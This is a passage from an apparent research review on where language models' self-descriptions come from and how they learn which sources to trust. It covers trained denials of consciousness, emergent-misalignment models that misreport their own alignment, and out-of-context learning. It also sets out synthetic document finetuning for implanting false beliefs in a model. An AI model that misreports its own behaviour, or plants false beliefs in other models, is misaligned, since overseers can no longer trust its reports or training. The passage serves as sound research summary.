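The ranking also doesn't show why a passage mattered. The signs that the Hal scene was fiction may have had no effect on the model, or the model may have treated the user's request as the start of a similar scene. Grosse and colleagues showed how to investigate such questions. They wrote training sentences about invented facts, changed one feature at a time and recalculated the influence. Putting the parts of a fact in the opposite order removed most of the influence. The same technique could test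 whether a heading that calls the Hal scene a novel changes its influence, but they did not try this.

More recent work has focused on whether influence scores can be trusted. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier studies of pretraining did not check whether the high-scoring documents had the property that mattered. It splits a corpus into text with and without a chosen property, then trains models with and without the text that has it to confirm where they learned the property. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive value of data attribution is explanation, since the examples that influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. Neither paper traces models' self-descriptions. *Story Imprinting* (2026), which studies how assistants take on traits from characters in stories, lists measuring influence in real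 pretraining runs as future work.

### Counting the words of denial

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced self-descriptions by counting phrases and testing models saved at many points in training. The study used two open model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a corpus collected before chatbot transcripts were common on the web. OLMo 2 was trained on newer data that included some of these transcripts.

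The main tests covered 66 pretraining checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), 34 from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and 32 from an OLMo 2 model with 1 billion. Šekrst also tested OLMo 2 after each post-training stage, and a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters to check whether size affected the results. These models, all far smaller than current assistants, generated about 90,000 continuations in total.

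The phrase counts came from four bodies of text: the Pile, a web corpus called Dolma v1.7, the example dialogues used in OLMo 2's post-training, and the pairs of answers used in its preference training. These are the rates per billion tokens, with the larger ones rounded:

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an AI language model | 0.00 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
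| as an AI, I | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I am a language model | 0.00 | 0.03 | 41 | 146 |
| I don't have personal opinions | 0.00 | 0.04 | 224 | 142 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.36 | 2.94 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have access | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

"As an AI language model" does not occur in the Pile's 383 billion tokens. It occurs 742 times in Dolma's 2.6 trillion tokens and 1,737 times in the example dialogues' 0.65 billion. The stock phrases of denial were therefore very rare in pretraining and much more common in the text that developers chose for post-training. The preference pairs include both preferred and rejected answers, so their counts don't show that annotators favoured these phrases.

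The rate of "I don't have feelings" is about 60 times as high in the example dialogues as in Dolma, but Dolma is so much larger that it contains the phrase 7,667 times and the dialogues only 114. Many of the web examples are presumably people talking about other people. In the dialogues, the speaker is an AI assistant, and the model is trained on them last.

The counts also match only exact wording, so they would miss an encyclopedia article explaining that computers have no feelings, or a philosopher's essay arguing that they might. They show where the formula came from, but not where a model learned the idea. Dolma v1.7 is also only a stand-in for OLMo 2's actual pretraining data, as Šekrst acknowledges.

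Šekrst tested the checkpoints more directly by giving each one the opening "As an AI language model, I don't have" and comparing the probabilities of six possible next words. After four trillion tokens of pretraining, OLMo 2 gave "access" 96% and "feelings" 0.13%. This roughly matches ordinary English, in which people write about lacking access far more often than about lacking feelings. Šekrst had expected the newer web data to teach OLMo 2 the chatbot's denial, but "feelings" stayed unlikely throughout pretraining and another 47 billion tokens of midtraining. Training on the example dialogues raised its probability to 25%.

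### From writing about an AI to answering as one

The study also put ten questions to the models, such as "Are you conscious?" and "Are you afraid of being shut down?" It presented each one in five ways: as a direct question, as a story in which someone asks a chatbot, as a question about who had produced a sentence like "I am conscious", as the start of a report of how a model answered, and as a question following a statement that the model had no inner life.

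Pythia described itself as an AI in only 62 of 42,500 continuations, and Šekrst read all 62 and judged them accidental. The model typically answered as a person would, for instance as someone talking about meditation. The OLMo 2 base model had learned to write AI characters without treating itself as an AI. It mentioned an AI in the third person in 29% of its continuations but seldom wrote as one, and 74% of the cases where it did were in the story setting.

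Post-training changed this in stages. A simple word-matching program sorted the answers into denials, affirmations and others, with these results for the ten questions:

| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | Base model | After example dialogues | After preference training | Released model | Released model, no chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes itself as an AI, all settings | 1.8% | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 5.2% |
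| Affirms, direct question | 30.0% | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% | 32.4% |
| Denies, direct question | 41.2% | 44.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% | 36.0% |
| Denies, told it has no inner life | 53.6% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 48.8% |

The example dialogues taught the model to speak as an AI. After preference training, it answered direct questions affirmatively half as often. The released model had also undergone reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but Šekrst did not measure that stage separately. The base model's rates mean little on their own, because the program counted any continuation containing a word such as "no" as a denial.

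The last column shows the effect of the chat template, the hidden text that marks whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst gave the released model the same questions as plain text, it answered much like the base model. This could partly be because plain text is unfamiliar to a model trained on chats. But the word test used plain text at every stage, and the released model still gave "feelings" 21%. Post-training had not removed the vocabulary, but the model's habit of denial depended on the format.

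The wording of the question also affected the answers. In the chat format, the released model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers. When Šekrst asked for one word without hedging, it denied being conscious 15 times and claimed to be conscious 9 times. It claimed to be conscious 3 times after the example dialogues alone, and 19 times when also told to ignore its guidelines. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 entries, with walks by a river and jogs through a park.

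### Are trained denials evidence?

Šekrst argues that a model's trained denials of consciousness tell us no more about its inner life than its affirmations do. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A first-person statement is evidence about the speaker's state only if "I" refers to the speaker and the state helps to produce the statement. A recording of someone saying that it is raining is no evidence about today's weather.
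2. Post-training made denial the model's usual answer by selecting certain texts.
3. The people who selected those texts could not observe the model's internal states, so they would have chosen the same texts whether the denials were true or false.
4. Nothing else shows that the denials depend on the states they describe.
5. The affirmations lack any demonstrated link to such states as well.
6. Neither kind of statement is therefore usable evidence about the model's inner life.

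The data support the second premise well for this OLMo 2 model. The third is also reasonable, but it isn't enough to establish the conclusion on its own. Children learn the word "pain" from adults who cannot feel the children's pain, yet the children's reports still depend on being in pain. Šekrst accepts this but replies that human reports have independent support. For example, they vary with the strength of a stimulus and stop under anaesthesia. There is no comparable evidence for models' statements about consciousness.

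So the argument depends on the fourth premise, which describes missing evidence. The study did not alter any internal state to see whether the answers changed. The argument supports the conclusion that nobody has shown these reports to be evidence, and Šekrst likewise describes the condition as "not met" rather than refuted.

The model's shifting answers are weaker evidence than they seem about whether it has access to its own states. Šekrst requires a report to stay the same when the prompt changes but the question does not. Telling the released model that it had no inner life raised its rate of denial on all ten questions, including "Are you made of parameters?", to which the true answer is yes. A small model so easily led about plain facts would give unstable answers about its states whether or not it had access to them.

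Denials and affirmations aren't quite comparable either. The study traced the stock denials to the example dialogues, but its phrase counts don't include "I am conscious", so it has no similar evidence about where affirmations come from. They may be a by-product of training the model to follow instructions, including the instruction to ignore its guidelines. A denial can also pass on the opinion of the developers who trained the model. It is then as credible as their reasons for that opinion, but it is not a self-report.

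It is possible for a model to meet this standard. Šekrst cites a 2025 experiment in which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything. The best models reported it correctly about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. This result links a report to an internal state, but not to one related to consciousness.

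A model's descriptions of its own behaviour are easier to check. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) examines models after further training on narrow sets of harmful examples. Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned. Models trained on insecure code or on bad security or legal content gave harmful answers about as often, but described themselves as aligned. So a model's description of its own behaviour can be accurate or badly wrong, and the description alone doesn't show which.

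### Larger models

DeTure (2026) looked for denials of preferences and experience in 4,595 conversations with 115 models from more than 25 providers, reported in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*. In the test, DenialBench, DeTure asks a model to invent a writing task purely for its own enjoyment, has it carry out the task, and then surveys it about what its thinking was like. Another language model labels the denials. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied experience in the later survey in 18.0%.

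Denial rates varied greatly by developer. OLMo 2 denied in 82% to 87% of conversations and the Qwen 3.5 models in 82% to 95%, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 5% on the opening request to 85% in the survey. DeTure takes the clustering as a sign that denial is a policy each laboratory chooses. This fits the OLMo 2 trace and extends it to a larger model, as the smallest models in the survey had about 21 billion parameters. But developers also differ in their pretraining data, so the survey can't show which training stage is responsible.

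DeTure also calls the denials misrepresentation and warns that training a model to misreport itself could make it less honest in general. A denial of experience misrepresents the model only if the model has experiences, and DenialBench does not measure whether it does. The case for misrepresentation is stronger when models deny having preferences, since models that did so still chose recurring themes such as thresholds and archives.

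Another approach is to check whether a model internally represents its denial of sentience as false. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, put 51 general questions about sentience to Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. They also trained classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it represented "yes" as the true answer. Some of the training questions were ones that models tend to answer untruthfully, such as whether they know how to make illegal drugs.

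Qwen3 32B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.97 when the questions were about humans and 0.12 when they were about itself. The most reliable classifier gave 0.98 and 0.07. That classifier did detect untruthful answers elsewhere, when the model denied knowledge of fraud or hacking that it probably had. Two other classifiers were less consistent, and their results tended to match the answer the prompt had told the model to give.

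This is good evidence that the models weren't hiding a belief that they are sentient, but it doesn't show how they came to represent the denial as true. Slocum and colleagues made a model treat a false law of gravity as true just by training it on documents, and thousands of example dialogues might do the same for "I am not conscious". The models' answers about language models in general were close to their answers about themselves, so they may have been applying a general claim about AI to themselves.

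Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, found that models' answers about their own experience varied greatly with what came earlier in the conversation. They told seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to focus on the act of focusing and keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Six models reported experience in 96% to 100% of trials, and the seventh in 66%. When the models instead wrote about Roman history or about consciousness as a concept first, or had no preparation, all but Claude 4 Opus reported experience in 0% to 2% of trials. Claude 4 Opus often reported experience in those conditions too.

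Berg and colleagues then adjusted patterns inside Llama 3.3 70B associated with deception and role-play. When they suppressed these patterns, the model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials, compared with 16% when they amplified them. Suppressing the patterns also made the model's answers more truthful on a separate test of common misconceptions. The researchers suggest that the models may be role-playing when they deny experience.

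The team also acknowledges a simpler possibility. People have written a great deal about their inner lives, and a model could imitate this writing without representing the imitation as role-play. The instructions resemble a guided meditation, and one Claude model answered with "Consciousness touching consciousness without resistance". None of the comparison prompts called for that style, so a better control would be a prompt for equally meditative writing about something other than the model's own processing.

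Kaiser and Enderby tried a similar prompt on their models before asking yes-or-no questions. These are the average probabilities of "yes":

| Model | About humans, normal prompt | About humans, self-focus prompt | About itself, normal prompt | About itself, self-focus prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

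The models became more likely to attribute sentience to themselves, as Berg and colleagues would predict. But Qwen and Llama also expressed much less confidence that humans are sentient, so the prompt seems to have made their answers less certain in general. Kaiser and Enderby add that most of the rise in self-attributed sentience came from a few questions, such as whether the models could attend to their own mental states.

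The Llama results also depend heavily on the test. Llama models almost never issued a denial in DenialBench, but Llama 3.1 70B mostly answered "no" when Kaiser and Enderby asked directly.

### Which self-descriptions could a pretraining label change?

The stock denial is the statement that labels on web pages are least likely to change. In OLMo 2, it came from the example dialogues, which the labels would not affect. Newer models such as K2-Horizon may differ because their pretraining data contains far more machine-written text. If assistants' disclaimers are common in that text, a model could learn them before post-training begins.

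Labels are more likely to help with statements about what an AI wants, especially about survival, power and shutdown. Influence functions linked the early assistant's refusal to science fiction, and OLMo 2's base model wrote as an AI mainly inside stories. A label could plausibly help a model keep fictional AI characters separate from its account of itself. It would have to cover more than fiction, though, because essays about AI risk influenced the assistant's other replies.

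Some self-descriptions probably come from writing about people, including OLMo 2's diary entries and perhaps the meditative reports of experience. The passage about the man dying in the desert was among the strongest influences on the assistant's refusal, and *Story Imprinting* reports that assistants absorb traits from human characters who resemble them. Labelling only documents about AI would miss these sources.

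Labels might also affect a model's claims about how language models work, what they can do and how often they cheat. Research papers and rumours both discuss these subjects, and evidence can settle many of the claims, so credibility ratings could be based on accuracy. Ratings for claims about AI minds would be much harder to justify, whoever assigned them. None of these studies has traced a model's factual claims about itself to particular pretraining documents.

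Any effect of a pretraining label would also have to persist through post-training, which can address a model's identity directly with very little text. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) used 1,200 short dialogues for each self-conception it tried to give a model. A pretraining label is therefore most likely to affect a model's answers to questions that the post-training dialogues don't cover.

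## Can a model learn from the data alone which sources to trust?

Developers would need labels less if models worked out for themselves which sources to believe. A corpus contains some evidence of which sources are reliable. If other documents usually agree with one site and contradict another, remembering the first site's claims will help a model predict those documents. Two groups of researchers built artificial datasets to test whether models learn this pattern through ordinary training.

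### Two invented news outlets

In *Taken out of context* (2023), Berglund, Stickland and colleagues studied how a model might learn facts about itself from its training data. Claims about an AI system can be outdated, mistaken or dishonest, so the model would need to learn which sources to follow.

The team finetuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Each chatbot had two conflicting descriptions, one headed "TechNews" and the other "BusinessNews". For instance, a chatbot might answer in German according to one description and answer every question incorrectly according to the other.

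For 40 of the chatbots, the data also contained confirming examples. These were further descriptions that named no outlet and matched one of the two versions. When TechNews was 75% reliable, they matched TechNews for about 30 of the 40 chatbots and BusinessNews for the other 10, chosen at random. The remaining 20 chatbots had only the two conflicting descriptions. After training, the team asked the model what each of these 20 did. The table gives averages over five training runs:

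| Reliability of TechNews | Answers matching TechNews | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 2 points |
| 90% | 100% | 0 points |
| 75% | 92% | 6 points |
| 50% | 60% | 7 points |

The 75% case is the most informative. A guesser who always followed TechNews would match it on all 20 chatbots. A guesser who followed it three times in four, copying the proportion in the data, would match it on 15. The model matched it on about 18, so it behaved more like the first guesser. If TechNews is correct on three quarters of new chatbots, always following it is also more accurate, giving the right answer 75% of the time, compared with 62.5% for following it three times in four (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

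Next-token prediction rewards the model for giving the TechNews version a probability of 0.75. A model that did exactly that would still match TechNews every time if it always gave its most likely answer, so matching TechNews does not mean that the model became sure of it.

The bottom row suggests a slight lean towards TechNews even when both outlets were equally reliable. This could be chance, or the name may make the outlet seem more likely to know about chatbots. TechNews was the better source in every other condition, so the lean would have raised those scores too. It is too small to explain the 92% score, but a version in which BusinessNews was the better source would have shown whether the name made a difference.

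In this experiment, an outlet counted as "reliable" if unattributed text agreed with it. The test questions named no outlet, so the model was in effect predicting what an unattributed description would contain. The result is encouraging because a user's plain question also names no outlet. But if most unattributed text had repeated an outlet's mistakes, the same training would have taught the model to follow that outlet.

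### Recalling a description and acting on it

The model only had to recall what a chatbot did. Berglund and colleagues also tried asking the model to act as the chatbot, in the way the more reliable outlet described, but their early results were inconclusive.

Acting on a description is much harder for a model than recalling it, even when no sources conflict. In another of the team's experiments, the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions as well as the largest. Yet the 175-billion-parameter model carried out the described task only 17% of the time, up from about 2% before finetuning, and it needed 300 paraphrases of each description to do so. When the team trained it on identical copies, it reached 6% at most. The experiment with the two outlets used no paraphrases, so this general difficulty could explain a failure to act there. Such a failure would be weak evidence about whether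 the model had learned which outlet to follow.

A description can still influence a model's behaviour after further training. The team finetuned one copy of LLaMA-7B on descriptions of chatbots, including a German-speaking one called Pangolin, and another copy on the same data without Pangolin. They then used reinforcement learning to train both copies to write film reviews as Pangolin. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German, which the English prompts never mentioned. After 500 training steps, the first copy was writing in German 88% of the time, while the second had never received the larger reward. If a model recalls mainly what its better sources reported, those sources may have more influence on what it later learns to do, but this experiment did not test that because it had no competing sources.

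### Does a source's record affect new claims?

Berglund and colleagues mixed all their documents together, so the model learned the outlets' records and the new descriptions at the same time. In their experiment with artificial sources, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on each source's record first and on the new claims afterward. They call the effect they found implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and here it is implicit because no step in the training procedure is designed to produce it.

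Their data covered 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each. The researchers replaced every name with an alias, a random string of five characters. A "definition" stated which person an alias stood for, and began with one of two tags that represented the sources. The tags were also random strings, so the model could not have learned from pretraining which to prefer. The experiment then went as follows:

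1. In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and on questions with answers, as separate documents. Definitions with the reliable tag named the right person for 1,000 aliases. Definitions with the unreliable tag named the wrong person for another 1,000. The model saw five of the six questions about each alias.
2. In the second stage, it trained only on definitions of new aliases, about 320 for each tag. There were no questions about these aliases, so treating the tags differently brought no benefit in this stage.
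3. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person in the definition.

*Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the paper, illustrates the design with the example below. The tags "qlvhtr" and "mzoepa" are made up, and the aliases are shortened to three letters.

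| | Reliable source | Unreliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Definition, first stage | qlvhtr xyz Cleopatra | mzoepa abc Socrates |
| Answers, first stage | xyz was a queen, born in the 1st century BC, who lived in Egypt | abc was a king who lived in the UK and died in the 19th century |
| Definition, second stage | qlvhtr bgn Darwin | mzoepa qwe Curie |
| Occupation given before the second stage | bgn: king | qwe: king |
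| Occupation given after the second stage | bgn: scientist | qwe: king |

In the first stage, treating xyz as Cleopatra helps the model predict "queen" and "Egypt", while treating abc as Socrates makes its predictions worse, because the answers about abc all fit some other person. After the second stage, the model has absorbed the claim about Darwin but not the one about Curie, since otherwise it would have answered "scientist" both times. "King" is a sensible guess for an unknown alias because the data contain many royals.

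The example shows the effect more clearly than the experiments did. The main experiment used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the researchers repeated it 20 times with new aliases and tags and a new division of the people. On average, the model answered more questions correctly about aliases defined with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences as small but significant. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, a kind of question that did not appear in training.

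In the first stage, the model did slightly worse on aliases with false definitions than on aliases with no definition. It had evidently absorbed some of the unreliable source's false claims, even though they made the training answers harder to predict.

### What makes the effect stronger or weaker

The researchers varied how well the tags predicted whether a definition was right. Tags that were right only half the time had no effect, and the effect grew as the tags became more accurate. At 95% accuracy, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable tag, even though the training data contained answers that contradicted the false ones. A model may therefore learn a reliable source's rare mistakes more readily than an unreliable source's correct claims.

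The effect was stronger in larger models, and among Pythia models it first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. This may be more because larger models know more than because they judge sources better, since the task works only if the model knows, for example, that Socrates did not live in the UK. The effect also appeared in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and in the larger GPT-Neo models, but results were mixed for T5-3B, which has a different architecture. The effect also appeared on a second dataset, about films, books and other creative works, though not in the two-stage version.

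The effect does not depend on pretraining on ordinary text. The researchers found a weak but statistically clear effect in a small model trained from scratch on a puzzle in which aliases stood for numbers. They also found it in an image classifier. This suggests that the effect comes from how neural networks learn in general and does not require understanding what a source is.

The effect depended strongly on batch size, the number of documents a model processes before each update to its weights. It weakened as batches grew and practically vanished when one batch held nearly the whole dataset of about 16,000 documents. But overall accuracy also fell, so the large batches may simply have made the model learn less.

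The effect also depended on word order. It appeared on the direct questions only when the person's name came last in the definition. When the alias came last, the model answered poorly and the tags made no difference. This fits a known weakness called the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Ordinary prose states facts in both orders, so a model might apply a source's track record to only some of its sentences.

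### A tag with no record

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also gave some second-stage definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. On direct questions, the model did better with these than with definitions that had the reliable tag. The researchers say they are unsure how to explain this. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag.

The two-stage experiment complicates the claim that models learn to trust reliable sources. The model learned less from a source with a bad record than from one with a good record, but there is much weaker evidence that a good record is better than none. If web training worked the same way, a model could discount a site that was often wrong and still learn as much from a site with no record, such as a small one that contributes only a few pages, as from a reliable one.

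### Why might this happen?

One proposed explanation concerns gradients, the same lists of how the loss changes with each weight that influence functions use. A small training step that lowers the loss on a definition, D, also changes the loss on a question about the same alias, Q:

change in loss on Q ≈ −step size × (gradient of D · gradient of Q)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose a toy model has two weights, the step size is 0.01 and the gradient for a definition is (3, 4). If the question's gradient is (4, 3), the sum is 24, and training on the definition lowers the loss on the question by 0.24. If the question's gradient is (4, −3), the sum is 0 and the loss on the question stays the same. In both cases the loss on the definition falls by about 0.25. A model can therefore learn to predict two sources equally well and still absorb more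 from one of them.

The gradient alignment hypothesis is that the first stage aligns the gradients of reliable definitions with those of their questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment for the second-stage aliases before the model had trained on any of them, and found that it was better for the reliable tag. The distance between the gradients was not smaller for that tag, probably because its gradients were also larger.

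That is good evidence that alignment is part of the process, but it does not establish the cause. Saying that a definition's gradient is aligned with its questions' gradients is close to saying that the model will absorb the definition, so we still need to explain why the first stage produces alignment for new aliases. The researchers point to earlier theoretical work showing that training in small batches favours weights at which different batches have similar gradients. This would explain why the effect weakened with larger batches, but it is hard to be sure because those runs also lost overall accuracy.

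Another proposal, selective retrieval, concerns how the model uses what it has stored. The model might store definitions slightly differently depending on which of the two tags they carry, and learn to retrieve only the reliable kind when answering. It would then store new definitions with the same tags in the same two ways.

To test this, the team trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity while it answered questions. With the standard word order, the classifiers could not detect which tag had accompanied an alias's definition, or whether the alias had been defined at all. So the model was probably not retrieving a stored tag before each answer. In a 2024 summary, Krasheninnikov and colleagues called the hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated". A revised version might still hold, in which the model retrieves only from the reliable store and gets noise when nothing is there.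 Simple classifiers can also miss information that the model represents in a more complicated form.

The researchers find it useful to think of the model as having learned the tags as words, with one meaning "is" and the other "isn't". They don't consider this an explanation, because nothing in training required the model to apply those meanings to new aliases. They also trained a model without the first stage, on definitions that used the actual words "is" and "is not" as tags. That model absorbed the "is" statements more than the "is not" statements when asked directly for a name, but not when asked about facts such as the person's country. So even a plain English denial did not reliably control what the model inferred from a statement.

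A later study, *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025), bears on whether models can remember how they learned something. The researchers finetuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on six sets of aliases, one after another. Classifiers reading the model's internal activity could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with more than 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes of training on all the data in mixed order, the classifiers still scored about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. With extra training, a model that had learned two sets could itself correctly report which one an alias belonged to about 80% of the time.

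A model can evidently keep some record of when it learned about a subject, even when ordinary training does not reward this. The record was much weaker for individual documents. When every alias appeared in both of two stages, with different questions in each, classifiers could identify the stage of a particular question only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even that signal. A model would need this document-level record, but of sources instead of dates, to keep a thriller's claims about an AI system apart from a newspaper's claims about the same system. The study also does not show that models use such information without being trained to.

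### When nothing marks the source

Without tags or outlet names, a model could still favour claims that fit with the rest of its data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training models from scratch on mathematical problems. In the main experiments, each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, in the same format and with nothing to identify the source. The errors were random in some datasets and followed one false rule for each type of problem in others.

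Suppose that half the answers in the data are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten different errors. A model that only copied these frequencies would give the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.05, a ratio of ten to one, even though it had no preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the possible wrong answers combined, which gives such a model a score of exactly 50%.

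By this measure, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct answer when the errors were random. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct answer on the same data. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the score was about 49%, and it stayed close to 50% in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The 86-million-parameter model and smaller ones also showed no preference for true Wikipedia paragraphs over versions in which every "France" had become "Japan" and every "Paris" had become "Tokyo".

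Frequency had a stronger effect. The model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90% when 80% did. The one exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. With that rule, the correct answer kept a small advantage, for reasons Krestnikov could not identify.

The study began with the idea that a model learns truth over error because truth is simpler to store than many unrelated errors. Two experiments designed to confirm this did not, and Krestnikov withdrew the earlier claim. Whether the model can predict the errors does seem to matter. This is a problem for a model learning about AI from fiction, because rebellious machines tend to behave alike across stories, which makes the stories more like a consistent false rule than scattered mistakes. Still, arithmetic problems are very different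 from novels, which carry many signs of genre that were deliberately left out of these datasets.

### Could it work for writing about AI?

This kind of learning would help with writing about AI only if other text confirmed or contradicted each source's claims. The artificial datasets contained a lot of such text. In the main experiment of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, each tag had 5,000 question-and-answer documents that bore on its reliability, and the model trained on them 20 times. Some claims about AI are also checked often on the web. If a site reports a release date or a benchmark score, many later documents will repeat or correct it. But few documents can settle whether AI systems secretly want to survive or whether a future system would resist shutdown, and most later text on those subjects is opinion or fiction.

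To the extent that training checks sources, it favors those that help a model predict other text, whether or not they are true. Knowing the plot of a famous film about a murderous computer helps a model predict reviews, essays, jokes and fan fiction, so by this standard the film is a better source than a careful technical report that nobody discusses. A model can learn that the events belong to the film, but it has to learn this from cues other than the film's usefulness. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the related worry that widespread conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could look reliable to a model because so many documents support them.

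A model would also have to apply a source's record of accuracy only to the relevant subjects. A company may describe its model's price and speed accurately and still be a poor guide to whether the model has experiences. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) discusses Learn2Discern, a benchmark by Ashkinaze and others that treats this as a central weakness of giving each source a single rating. Studies like these usually describe the source in the prompt, so they test how a model uses a record, not how it learns one in training. The tag experiments show that a model can extend a source's record to new, unchecked claims, but because every claim from a source was of the same kind, they don't show whether the model would also extend that record to other subjects. If it does, a laboratory that reported its benchmark scores accurately would also gain influence over what its models believe about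 their own minds.

The model must also be able to recognise the source. The artificial sources had a fixed name or string directly before every claim, but most web pages reach a model without one. Slocum and colleagues added reputable names to false documents, with little effect. Those names had no track record within the experiment for the model to learn from, whereas the tags did.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe their datasets as toys and call for tests on the data that real models train on. For writing about AI, it would be practical to start with claims that later text confirms or contradicts, such as release dates and benchmark results. Researchers could take sites that often got these wrong and test whether a model absorbs less from their new claims than from those of more accurate sites. They could then test whether the sites' records also affect how much the model absorbs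 from their claims about AI motives.

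## Does a document that looks credible teach a model more?

The tags in the implicit meta-learning experiments were random strings, so a model could learn how reliable each tag was only from its track record. Ordinary documents have more familiar marks of credibility, such as a famous university, a named expert or technical language. Slocum and colleagues tested marks like these as part of a study of how to make a model believe something false.

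### Training a model to believe a false claim

Their main method was synthetic document finetuning. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), it works like this:

1. The researchers write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes supporting evidence and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document that might exist in that world, thinks of ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them.
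3. The researchers put the same short prefix, DOCTAG, in front of every synthetic document.
4. They mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and train the model on the mixture by next-token prediction.

The documents average about 500 tokens, so the model trains on about 20 million tokens for a single claim. Writing them cost about $80 per claim. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. The main tests covered 24 false claims, from believable news events to absurdities such as an inverse cube law of gravity.

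Slocum and colleagues use "belief" for a pattern of behaviour, and they measured its depth in three ways:

- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in related tasks? They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** Does the model keep to the claim under pressure? They told it that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
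- **Internal representation.** They trained classifiers to separate true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity, then checked which side the claim fell on.

The method did well on all three measures for most claims, and worst on the absurd ones. When the researchers put a false claim in the prompt instead, the model used it in related tasks but often dropped it when challenged. Slocum and colleagues take this as a sign that prompting doesn't change the underlying belief. A model told to pretend that a claim was true also gave it up when told to scrutinise its answers. The finetuned models mostly kept their claims when told to do the same, so they were probably not just pretending to believe the documents.

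A stricter classifier, trained on a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true claims implanted, still picked out most of the false ones. It missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five dated before then.

### Famous names, invented names and no names

The team had Claude rewrite the finished documents to change how credible they looked, while changing as little else as possible, and then trained a new model on each version.

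| Change to the documents | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| Well-known, credible people and institutions | No difference |
| Believable invented people and institutions | No difference |
| No affiliations or other marks of credibility | No difference |
| Everyday words in place of technical language | Weaker on some tests |

The paper presents these results in a bar chart without exact values, so "no difference" here means "no strong effect", and there could still be a gap of a few points.

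The drop with everyday language is hard to interpret. It was clearest on a test that uses technical descriptions of the claim, which may have been less familiar to a model trained on plain wording. Rewriting the documents in everyday language also changed more than swapping names would, and often made them generic. Slocum and colleagues conclude that technical marks of authority may matter a little.

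Consistency and directness mattered much more. In a separate test, the team began with poor documents that contradicted the claim they were meant to teach, supported it vaguely and contained unfilled placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions strengthened the model's belief in the claim a lot, and so did stating the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

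The number of documents also mattered. Belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and absurd claims needed more. With the amount of training held constant, using 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 reduced belief in one absurd claim from 80% to 50% but did not reduce belief in plausible claims. More varied documents had little effect on answers to direct questions, but they greatly increased the model's use of the claim in related tasks.

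Training also implanted a false answer more easily when the original model gave that answer a higher probability. A conflict with what the model has already learned may therefore make a claim harder to implant, while the claim's source has little effect. This offers some protection against a false claim such as an inverse cube law, but less against claims about the motives of future AI systems, because there is little settled knowledge for them to contradict.

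One result suggests that a document's form matters somewhat. Documents worked better than plain explanatory text that stated the same claim directly, even when both had the same number of tokens. This may be another effect of variety, since articles, textbooks and reports present a claim in different ways.

### A tag that limits mentions

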